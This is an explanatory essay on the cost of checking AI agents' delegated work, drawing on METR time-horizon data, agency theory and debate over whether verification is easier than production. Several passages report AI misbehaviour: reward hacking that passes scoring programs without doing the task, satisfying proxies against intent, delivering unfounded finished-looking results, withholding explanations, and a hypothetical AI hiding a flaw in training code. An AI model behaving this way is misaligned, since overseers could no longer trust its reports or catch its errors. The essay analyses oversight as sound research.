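# The cost of checking AI work as delegated tasks grow longer and more autonomous

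## What it costs to check delegated work

Delegation means having someone else do a task on one's behalf, as a homeowner does with a builder, a pension fund with an asset manager, or a doctor with a laboratory. People and firms now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a company database, and can work through jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days. (Economists use "agent" in an older, wider sense, for anyone who acts on another's behalf.) Someone then has to decide whether the delegated work is good, which also takes time and effort.

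The buyer is the person or firm that pays for the work and lives with the result. The overseer is whoever is responsible for checking it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to their landlord is both. At a software company, the overseer may be an engineer who approves a change, while the firm and its customers live with any faults.

Verification means finding out whether delegated work meets the buyer's interests. This takes more than looking for errors, since a program can run flawlessly and still do something the buyer never wanted. Verification cost is the total of expert time, tools, waiting, and the time needed to reconstruct the context of the work. People tend to forget the last of these. An engineer reviewing code she did not write has to learn what the old code did and which alternatives the author rejected before she can judge the new code. The author learned this while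 writing it.

Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, three business-school researchers, have built an economic model around the cost of checking AI work. As Murray summarises it in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, AI lowers the cost of producing work but not the cost of judging it, so the limited supply of human checking caps the economic gains. His supporting figures mostly measure production, such as the rise from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year on SWE-bench, a test of AI coding. They show that output has become easier to get, but there are fewer measurements of how much harder it has become to check.

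### Ways to check, and what makes them expensive

Suppose an agent prepares a small company's tax return. An accountant can read the return line by line, or she can go through the log to see which documents the agent opened and which it skipped. The company can also file the return and wait to see whether the tax authority objects. These checks catch different errors. For example, a return may add up but omit a bank account the agent never looked at, which the accountant could discover from the log but not from the return. Waiting takes none of the accountant's time, but an objection may come years later, with a penalty.

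Watching an agent while it works is the most demanding of these, because it occupies the overseer for the whole task. It is also impractical for heavy users, who run many agents at once. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of figures that OpenAI released in November, reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. The agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. No one can follow that much work live, so examining the process means reading the logs afterwards, or a sample of them.

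Whatever method the overseer uses, checking takes more effort when the task is longer, when the system is more autonomous (it makes more decisions and takes more actions between human checks), and when judging the work requires more expertise. These often increase together, but they don't have to.

Reconciling a year of a sports club's bank statements with its receipts follows one simple rule, so any patient member of the club could check the work, but checking takes hours because there are hundreds of entries. Rearranging a cancelled trip might take a person twenty minutes, and judging the result needs no training. But an agent with a credit card and access to the inbox can rebook the flight, cancel a hotel, accept a voucher in place of a refund and write to the client before anyone looks. The traveller then has to find out what the agent did as well as whether it was right, and some of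 it can't be undone. The dose of a drug for a patient with failing kidneys is a single number with no chain of actions behind it, but only someone with medical or pharmaceutical training can tell whether it is safe.

The supply of expertise is also a problem. People learn to judge work largely by doing it, and Murray reports Catalini's warning that AI is taking over the entry-level jobs where they used to learn.

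### How long the tasks have become

Of the three, length has the best measurements, which come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the task.

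METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It runs an agent on each task six times. Then it fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

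ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · ln(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is the t that makes the right-hand side zero. The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by 4^(−1/b). If b is small, success declines only gently as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is far below the 50% horizon.

The table's figures for GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 come from the January 2026 edition of the series, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The later figures come from METR's data file as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduced it in October, after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March.

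| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
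| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019. METR's January figures put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days since 2024. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could no longer support measurements above 16 hours.

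Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a newer edition on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with results from a suite of much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A work week is longer than forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which describes a middle estimate of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and roughly a one-in-five chance of anything above 40.

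The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite and estimated the rest.

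Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the straight line in METR's formula. He refitted the data with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Equal multiples in the table therefore don't represent equal progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

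METR says a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, so it doesn't measure autonomy. Agents usually finish such a task several times faster than a person would. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon doesn't cover work in general. The human times are those of someone new to the project, such as a recently hired contractor, and an insider might need far less time.

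The most important limit of METR's task-length series, as evidence about checking, is that METR chose tasks with clear success criteria that a computer can score. Once somebody has written the scoring program, checking these tasks takes almost no work. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead. People still have to check some of the computer-scored runs, because some satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Several human reviewers go through the runs that look suspicious. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, although METR estimates that the runs themselves should need about a day.

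The November edition also includes tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff graded them, finding none useful. The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff finding none of the evaluations useful, but either way the models perform well below their level on coding.

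Results from ordinary work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague requests and broken tools. Naam calculates that the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap exists because benchmarks time newcomers to the work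 rather than insiders, which he says could explain a factor of up to ten. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, which makes any trend in its numbers harder to interpret.

### When a check is worth its price

Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours at $100 an hour, so doing it oneself costs $800. An agent attempts it for $20 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the agent fails and nobody notices, the buyer loses L dollars, for example because a filing contains a wrong figure or a system goes down.

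A buyer who leaves the work unchecked pays $20 and loses L one time in five, so the average cost is 20 + 0.2L.

A buyer who checks the work pays $200 for a 2-hour review that catches 90% of failures. When the review catches a failure, the person redoes the work from scratch. This happens 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9) and adds $144 on average. In another 2% of cases, the review misses the failure. The average total is $20 + $200 + $144 + 0.02L, or $364 + 0.02L.

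| Loss from an uncaught failure (L) | Unchecked | Checked | Doing it oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $120 | $374 | $800 |
| $5,000 | $1,020 | $464 | $800 |
| $50,000 | $10,020 | $1,364 | $800 |

Delegating the work without checking it is cheapest when L is below about $1,900. Delegating and checking is cheapest from there up to about $21,800, and above that doing the work by hand is cheapest. Without the option of a review, working by hand would become cheaper than delegating at $3,900, so in this example the review makes delegation worthwhile for values of L between $3,900 and about $21,800.

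The point where checking starts to pay has a simple form. Write w for the hourly wage, T for the hours the task takes, h for the hours of review, and c for the share of failures that the review catches. Checking beats not checking when

L > wT + wh / ((1 − p) · c)

The first term is the cost of redoing the work. The second is the average cost of the reviews needed to find one failure, which is $200 divided by 0.18, or about $1,111. The agent's price does not appear because the buyer pays it with or without review. It matters only when choosing between delegating and working by hand. Raising it from $20 to $100 lowers the upper limit for checked delegation from $21,800 to $17,800.

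Review time matters far more. Each extra hour raises the loss at which checking starts to pay by about $560 and lowers the loss at which working by hand becomes the cheapest choice by $5,000. Once the review takes more than about 5.6 hours, checking is not the cheapest choice at any value of L. The conclusions for long delegated work therefore depend largely on how review time grows with the length of the task.

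A more reliable agent also makes it reasonable to check less. At 95% success, the buyer should leave the work unchecked until L passes roughly $5,200, so the rare failures below that threshold go uncaught. At the 35% success rate that OpenAI reported for tasks of four to eight hours, checking is cheapest only when L is between about $1,140 and $1,720. Above that range, so much of the work would need redoing that the buyer does better to start by hand. The 80% in the example is generous for real work of this length, and even for benchmark tasks of early 2026, since Naam reads Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours.

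The arithmetic assumes that the person never fails, that the reviewer never rejects good work and that the buyer knows all the numbers. The last assumption is the weakest. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases at monitoring model training and in 25% at writing code for the systems that run the models, so a company-wide average would be misleading for both. METR found that success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the agent can't replace checking on the tasks where it always fails. A buyer can't tell which tasks those are without having already verified many results, and the formula leaves out the cost of learning the success rate.

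The threshold also depends on who decides whether to review. If that person bears the full cost of reviewing and redoing the work but only a tenth of the loss, checking is worthwhile for them only once L reaches about $19,100, ten times the buyer's threshold.

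## Costly monitoring and the drift of control to the better informed

Economists study conflicts of interest like this one, between overseer and buyer, in agency theory. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something that requires the agent to make some decisions for the principal. A homeowner is the principal of her builder, and shareholders are the principals of a chief executive. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes put his interests ahead of the principal's.

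Jensen and Meckling add up three costs. The principal pays for monitoring, which in their usage includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. The agent pays for bonding, which means guaranteeing that he won't harm her or that he will compensate her if he does. His decisions will still differ somewhat from the ones that would be best for her, and the residual loss is the dollar value of what she loses as a result. Managers also hire outsiders, such as independent auditors, to vouch for them, and issuers of securities pay for credit ratings for much the same reason.

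In the earlier example of an $800 task, where an uncaught failure loses $5,000, the $200 review is monitoring, and the failures it misses are a residual loss of another $100 on average. A seller who promised to cover the cost of a faulty tax return would be bonding. These terms fit AI agents imperfectly, because Jensen and Meckling's loss comes from conflicting interests, while an AI agent may be unable to do the task, and rewards and penalties can't do much about that.

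### Which reports to audit and which evidence to use

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when a principal should pay to find out the truth. An investor funds a business whose return only the owner can see, unless someone pays for an audit. If the contract must specify in advance which reports trigger an audit, the best contract sets a fixed payment. The owner makes that payment without an audit when the return is above some threshold, and an audit follows only if he reports a return too low to pay it. Bonds with bankruptcy and insurance policies with deductibles both have this structure.

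The owner gains nothing by lying about the size of a good year's profit, since the payment is the same for all good years. He could save money only by falsely reporting a bad year, so only reports of bad years need an audit.

Townsend also found that auditing the bad reports at random can beat auditing all of them, because the threat of an audit can keep people honest even if most audits never take place. For example, someone who gains $100 from an undetected lie, but loses the gain and pays a $900 penalty if caught, has no reason to lie once the chance of an audit reaches 10%. With a penalty of $9,900, a 1% chance is enough. If the only consequence is losing the gain, the audit has to be certain.

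Both results are harder to apply to delegated work. A borrower gains by falsely reporting poor results, but a contractor or an AI agent gets its work accepted by reporting success, such as "finished, all tests pass". The reports worth auditing are therefore the claims of success, which make up a larger share of all reports as AI agents improve. Random audits still catch some errors, but they deter errors only if there is a penalty for being caught.

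Townsend's audits reveal everything. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considered evidence that is merely suggestive. His principal sees the outcome x but not the agent's effort a, and can also base pay on a signal y. The best pay s satisfies

G′(x − s) / U′(s) = λ + μ · f_a(x, y, a) / f(x, y, a)

G and U are the principal's and the agent's utility functions, λ and μ are constants, f is the probability density of x and y given effort a, and f_a is the rate at which that density changes with effort. The last ratio measures how strongly the evidence suggests that the agent worked hard. If it varies with y, pay should vary with y too. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If it's possible to tell which part broke, the best contract pays him more for the same running time when he couldn't have maintained that part.

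Holmstrom proved that a free signal, however noisy, has value if and only if it carries information about effort beyond what the outcome reveals. His proof accounts only for small changes in the agent's effort, a shortcut known as the first-order approach. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that also accounts for large changes.

Holmstrom's result is a good argument for keeping the logs that AI agents produce at almost no cost, but a weaker one for reading them, because reading takes expert time and the theorem doesn't show how valuable a signal is. Holmstrom suggests investigating only after a bad outcome, or at random. His principal uses evidence to set pay, whereas buyers of AI work mostly want to know whether to accept the work. A log can help with that even if it doesn't affect what the AI agent receives.

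### Effort goes where the measure is

Basing rewards on imperfect evidence can also make the work worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend less time on writing and on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor who divides his attention between something nobody can measure, such as care, and something anyone can, such as finishing on time. They assume that the job is worthless without care, and that the contractor will do some work without extra pay. Suppose, for example, that he is content to work ten hours, and that the job's value is the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. On a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he splits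 his time, so the owner can ask for five hours of each, for a value of 25. Any bonus for speed makes him spend all his time on speed, and the value falls to zero. The best contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

AI developers face a similar problem when they train models on work that a computer can score. The reward hacking that METR found is much like a contractor's rushing to earn a bonus. The remedy of weakening the bonus is harder to copy, because it relies on a worker who does a fair job without one. Whether a model trained with weaker rewards for passing tests would do the same depends on the rest of its training.

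Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a remedy that asks less of the worker. When performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict what else workers do with their time, because removing a competing activity encourages work on the task much as a reward would. Budget limits and operating rules serve a similar purpose in Jensen and Meckling's account. Spending caps and restricted file access are the equivalents for AI agents, and they work even if the agent has no motives.

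### Formal and real authority

In the theories so far, the principal knows what she wants done, but she may also hire an agent to find out which option is best. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A director who signs whatever her engineers recommend has formal authority, but the engineers have real authority.

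In their model, the principal and the agent look into several possible projects. Nobody can describe the projects in advance, so the contract can only specify who has the right to choose. With probability E, the principal learns how good each project is, at a cost g(E) that rises with E. The agent learns this with probability e. Her favourite project is worth B to her, and his is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests align.

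If she has investigated successfully, she picks her favourite and gets B. Otherwise, if the agent knows the answer, he proposes his own favourite. She approves it because αB is better than nothing, and she would risk picking something much worse on her own. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Raising E slightly gains her B and gives up the eαB she would have received by approving. She stops where the net gain equals the marginal cost of looking:

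B(1 − eα) = g′(E)

With B = 1 and g(E) = E²/2, this becomes E = 1 − eα. The table uses α = 0.9.

| Chance the agent knows (e) | Chance the principal finds out (E) | Chance the agent's proposal goes through unexamined | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

As the agent becomes better informed, the principal checks less and the agent's choices prevail more often, although the principal keeps formal authority throughout. Her payoff also rises, so approving without looking is the right choice for her if α really is 0.9. The quadratic cost is a simplification (Aghion and Tirole assume that the marginal cost of becoming informed rises without limit near certainty), so only the direction of the changes matters.

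Control also drifts to the agents when a principal spreads her attention over many of them, because she looks less at each. If the cost of monitoring depends on her total attention, a principal with m identical agents sets E at (1 − eα)/m. With e at 0.5, E falls from 0.55 for one agent to 0.14 for four and 0.03 for sixteen. Many OpenAI researchers were running AI agents in these numbers last autumn.

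Oversight also weakens when several people share the benefit of looking. With the same numbers, ten co-owners who each receive a tenth of the gain together have a 33% chance of finding out, compared with 55% for a single owner.

Urgency matters too, because a project loses value while the principal studies it. Leaving out discounting, Aghion and Tirole's principal approves without looking at all when

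α / (1 − α) ≥ hT

where T is how long the project will stay useful and h is her initial chance per hour of working out the answer. With h at 10% and α at 0.9, she waves through anything that will be obsolete within 90 hours. At α = 0.5, the limit is 10 hours.

### Trusting the agent too much

The principal has to choose E using her estimate of α, which may be wrong. In the next table, e stays at 0.95 and she believes α is 0.9, so she always sets E at 0.145 and expects a payoff of 0.87.

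| True α | E she would choose if she knew | Payoff she gets | Best payoff available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

A principal working alone would get 0.5 in this example. Misjudging the agent leaves her worse off than that once the true α is less than half of what she believes. The loss from checking too rarely is e²(believed α − true α)²/2, so small mistakes do little harm. The same mistake causes a larger loss with a better-informed agent, because she approves more of his proposals.

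She is also slow to discover the mistake, because she can compare his choice with hers only when both of them know the answer. That happens in about 28 of 100 decisions at e = 0.5 and in about 14 at e = 0.95. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that both prefer the same project. Those 14 comparisons would then produce one or two disagreements if α is 0.9 and about three if it is 0.8, so 100 decisions are too few to tell the two values apart.

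Aghion and Tirole also give a version in which the principal starts looking only after the agent has made a proposal, which is closer to reviewing finished work. In that version the condition becomes B(1 − α) = g′(E), and e drops out. With the same cost function, she examines 10% of proposals when α is 0.9, however often the agent has something to propose. An overseer who reviews finished work therefore has no reason to check a smaller share of it just because an AI agent completes more tasks. She should do so only if a larger share of what the agent delivers is what the buyer wants.

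Aghion and Tirole's agent admits when he doesn't know, because a bad project would hurt him too. An AI agent may hand over a finished-looking result either way, so the model may also understate how much checking AI work needs. Suppose the AI agent always proposes something, and a proposal made in ignorance loses the principal ten times what a good one earns her. With e at 0.95 and α at 0.9, the average value of an unexamined proposal falls from 0.855 to 0.355, and she should set E at about 0.65 rather than 0.15.

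### What carries over to AI agents

The principal's side of this argument applies well to AI agents because it doesn't involve wages. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent receives constant pay and doesn't respond to money. The principal's choice depends on how often the agent knows the answer and how well the agent's proposals serve the principal (α). Training on the wrong target can put α below 1, as a human's career interests can, so control can drift to an AI agent whether or not it has interests of its own.

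The agent's side of the model is more doubtful when applied to AI. Aghion and Tirole's agent gets a private benefit b from his favourite project, and he works up to the point where (1 − E)b equals his marginal cost of effort. He therefore works harder when the principal interferes less. This is their main reason for sometimes giving the agent formal authority as well. It also leads them to conclude that the best-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded, because this makes a promise to leave people alone believable. Developers determine most of what an AI agent can do before any buyer uses it, and there is little reason to think that it tries harder for a buyer who seldom overrules it. If it doesn't, the buyer lacks this reason to give up the right to overrule it. Keeping that right is easy, but it protects the buyer only when she checks the agent's work.

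The same doubt applies to how much the AI agent will help a buyer check its work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate will make the principal's investigation easier only if β > e, where β is the share of his benefit that he keeps when she chooses and e is the probability that he is informed. Once he is almost always well informed, he prefers that she remain uninformed. An AI agent without a stake in the choice would have no such reason to withhold an explanation, but training that rewards approval could have a similar effect.

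Wages, dismissal and reputation deter people because people want income and future work, but it is disputed what, if anything, deters a model. One candidate is training, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others. These penalties come before the buyer's task, so a buyer who catches an error deters nothing unless the developer learns of it and trains on it. Deterrence can also work on the company that sells the system, which can lose customers or owe damages. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) put much of their hope in this second approach. They expect businesses to earn money by insuring the results of AI work, and they want liability rules that make firms pay for the harm their unchecked systems do to others. In Jensen and Meckling's terms this is bonding, because the seller guarantees the work.

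Liability gives the seller a reason to improve α, but it doesn't make the work easier to inspect. An insurer has to know how often the work goes wrong to set a price, so somebody still has to verify much of it. Buyers who can't measure harm will also have trouble claiming for it. Catalini and colleagues describe AI agents that satisfy measurable proxies while violating unmeasured intent, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers might. A warranty based on those proxies would pay nothing in such cases.

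Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between approving everything in advance and giving up control, which they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without permission, and the principal can reverse the decision at a cost. She reverses it only when the stakes are large enough. Software teams can work this way with AI agents because they can restore an earlier version of the code. The traveller whose AI agent has accepted a voucher and written to a client can undo less.

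### Who decides in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who makes the decisions when people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

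Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about sixteen when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

These figures don't show real authority moving, because Anthropic gives one average for the whole seven months and no trend in the shares. Over that time, bug fixing fell from 33% to 19% of sessions and operating software rose from 14% to 21%, so even a shift in the average might reflect different tasks. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person present. Anthropic calls these a substantial share of activity, and people presumably decide less in them.

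It is also unclear how much real authority Claude's 80% share of execution decisions represents. A programmer who could judge the code but doesn't care which of two file layouts Claude picks has chosen not to use her authority, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. Someone who accepts code they can't read has lost control in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Anthropic's percentages don't separate these cases because they measure who made each decision, not whether the user examined it.

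Differences between users suggest that some of the delegation is deliberate. Claude took about twelve actions per instruction in sessions where the user seemed expert at the task and about five where the user seemed a novice. The gap narrowed but remained after Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's occupation. Anthropic's rating of expertise depends partly on how precisely people phrase their directions, and precise directions should bring an AI agent's choices closer to what the user wants. That would raise α and justify giving the agent more autonomy.

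The 30% of planning decisions that Claude made may matter more to the user than the code, since planning includes deciding what counts as done. A user who leaves that decision to the AI agent also lets it choose the standard for checking its work.

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates, correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect them to be rejected. For coding agents, the nearest equivalent would be the percentage of examined choices that users reverse, measured monthly on similar tasks.

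## Is checking easier than doing?

In the 8-hour task example, checking was worthwhile because a 2-hour review caught most failures. Whether reviews of longer tasks can stay that quick depends partly on whether judging work is easier than producing it, a general question that AI researchers have argued about for years.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is usually easier than doing it. He proposes that AI systems do most alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend, while people concentrate on evaluating it. This helps only if evaluating the research takes less work than doing it. Leike notes that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and that shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Employers also spend far less time evaluating staff than the staff spend working.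 He argues that these evaluations must be somewhat informative, because otherwise promotions and dismissals would be random.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, which the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he says he thinks the gap varies greatly between tasks. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

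John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks checking is hard for most things people buy or delegate. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers items in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched almost any of them, he would find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for the flaw when he bought the item, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way.

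Leike and Wentworth are partly addressing different questions. Leike compares the effort of checking with the effort of doing, while Wentworth is concerned with how much a check misses. Designing a better refrigerator would take Wentworth far longer than finding the flaws in his own, so he could agree with Leike that checking is easier and still own a bad refrigerator because his checks missed its flaws.

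### Answers that come with their own proof

Sudoku fits Leike's claim. Solving a puzzle may mean trying many combinations, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Factoring is a more extreme case. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

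NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate. A certificate is evidence that a computer can check in time that grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem, such as the finished grid or the pair of primes. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved comparably fast. Leike cites this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, in support of his claim.

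The conjecture that P ≠ NP is weaker support than it seems for the claim that checking is easier than doing, because NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. It implies that finding an answer to such a problem can be much harder than checking one, but not that most delegated tasks are problems of this kind. Wentworth's example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He can't state that condition precisely enough for anyone to prove that a refrigerator meets it.

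Certificates may also exist for only one of the two possible answers. A finished grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but it doesn't prove that there is no other solution, and for large grids nobody knows a short proof of that which works in general. Buyers often need to know that something is absent, such as errors in their accounts or security holes in their software. (A checker can sometimes do without a short certificate by questioning a more powerful prover, in what computer scientists call an interactive proof.)

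Some things are easy to make but impossible to check in general. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops. In practice, a buyer can insist on a program so simple that it obviously stops, which makes the seller responsible for providing evidence along with the answer. This works when the buyer knows that she doesn't understand something. As a commenter on Wentworth's post points out, the risk is greater when the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something.

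### Proofs, audits, strategies and research results

A mathematical proof written in a formal language is as easy to check as a sudoku, because a program can confirm each step. Proofs in journals skip steps that a referee has to fill in. Wei notes that an answer key makes any competition problem trivial to check, but somebody had to solve the problem to write the key, and open problems don't have one. Even a perfect check only confirms the theorem as stated, so somebody still has to read the statement and decide whether it is the result they wanted.

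How easy a security audit is to check depends on what the auditor finds. An auditor who finds a hole can demonstrate it, and the client can confirm it quickly, but if the auditor finds nothing, the client would have to repeat the search to be sure.

Wentworth raises the same difficulty about code from a contractor. Software tools can prove that code meets a formal specification, but he thinks writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code. Leike partly agrees, saying that a malicious AI system could hide a flaw in training code by manipulating its source of random numbers, and that a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. He adds that if the code might be too dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

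AI assistance helps auditors by pointing out flaws that a person can then confirm. Leike cites an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. But finding more flaws doesn't establish that none remain.

A business strategy has no certificate at all. Catalini, Hui and Wu use strategy as an example of a task whose right answer depends on subtle variables that are costly to measure. A reviewer can check a strategy's arithmetic and logic in an afternoon. To judge whether the company should enter a proposed market, she has to investigate its customers and competitors, which is most of what the strategist did, and consider options the document leaves out. She can save time by relying on her experience, but then the accuracy of her verdict depends on how good that experience is.

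Leike estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review (four reviewers at three hours each). When two of the conference's committees reviewed the same papers, they made the same accept-or-reject decision 77% of the time, which Leike calls incredibly high given the difference in effort.

The 77% agreement is less impressive when compared with chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the committees are right, since both may like the same weak papers. Leike limits his conclusion, saying that evaluation is easier at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. But someone who wants to rely on a paper's result needs to know whether it is true. Wentworth says he can check a single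 biology paper for manipulated statistics or badly faked data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to tell reliably whether its main claim is right. Checking the claim could require running the experiment again.

In these examples, checking whether work looks competent is nearly always faster than doing the work. Checking whether it contains a serious mistake saves much less time, unless the work comes with evidence that shows whether it contains one.

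### How review time grows with the task

Whether checking stays easy as tasks get longer depends on how they get longer. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

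Review time stays the same as tasks get longer when a test can show whether the work is correct. If a program must convert one file format into another, the buyer can run it on a thousand sample files and compare the results with the expected output, whether the program took a day or a month to write. Somebody has to prepare the samples, but can reuse them for every later attempt. The test also has to cover what the buyer cares about, which tends to be harder for larger programs.

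When a person has to read everything, as with the sports club's bank statements or the translation of a book, review time grows in proportion to the number of pages. Several reviewers can divide the reading, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours.

Review time can grow faster than the task when choices interact. Suppose an 8-hour task involves 10 choices, an 80-hour task involves 100, and the reviewer has to check that every pair of choices is compatible. At one minute per pair, the short task's 45 pairs take 45 minutes and the long task's 4,950 pairs take 82.5 hours, so reviewing the long task takes more time than doing it. Real work rarely requires checking every pair. Engineers divide software into modules so that most choices don't affect one another, and a reviewer can skip pairs that are obviously unrelated.

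Rebuilding the context of the work also takes longer, because a longer task leaves the reviewer more failed fixes and rejected alternatives to reconstruct.

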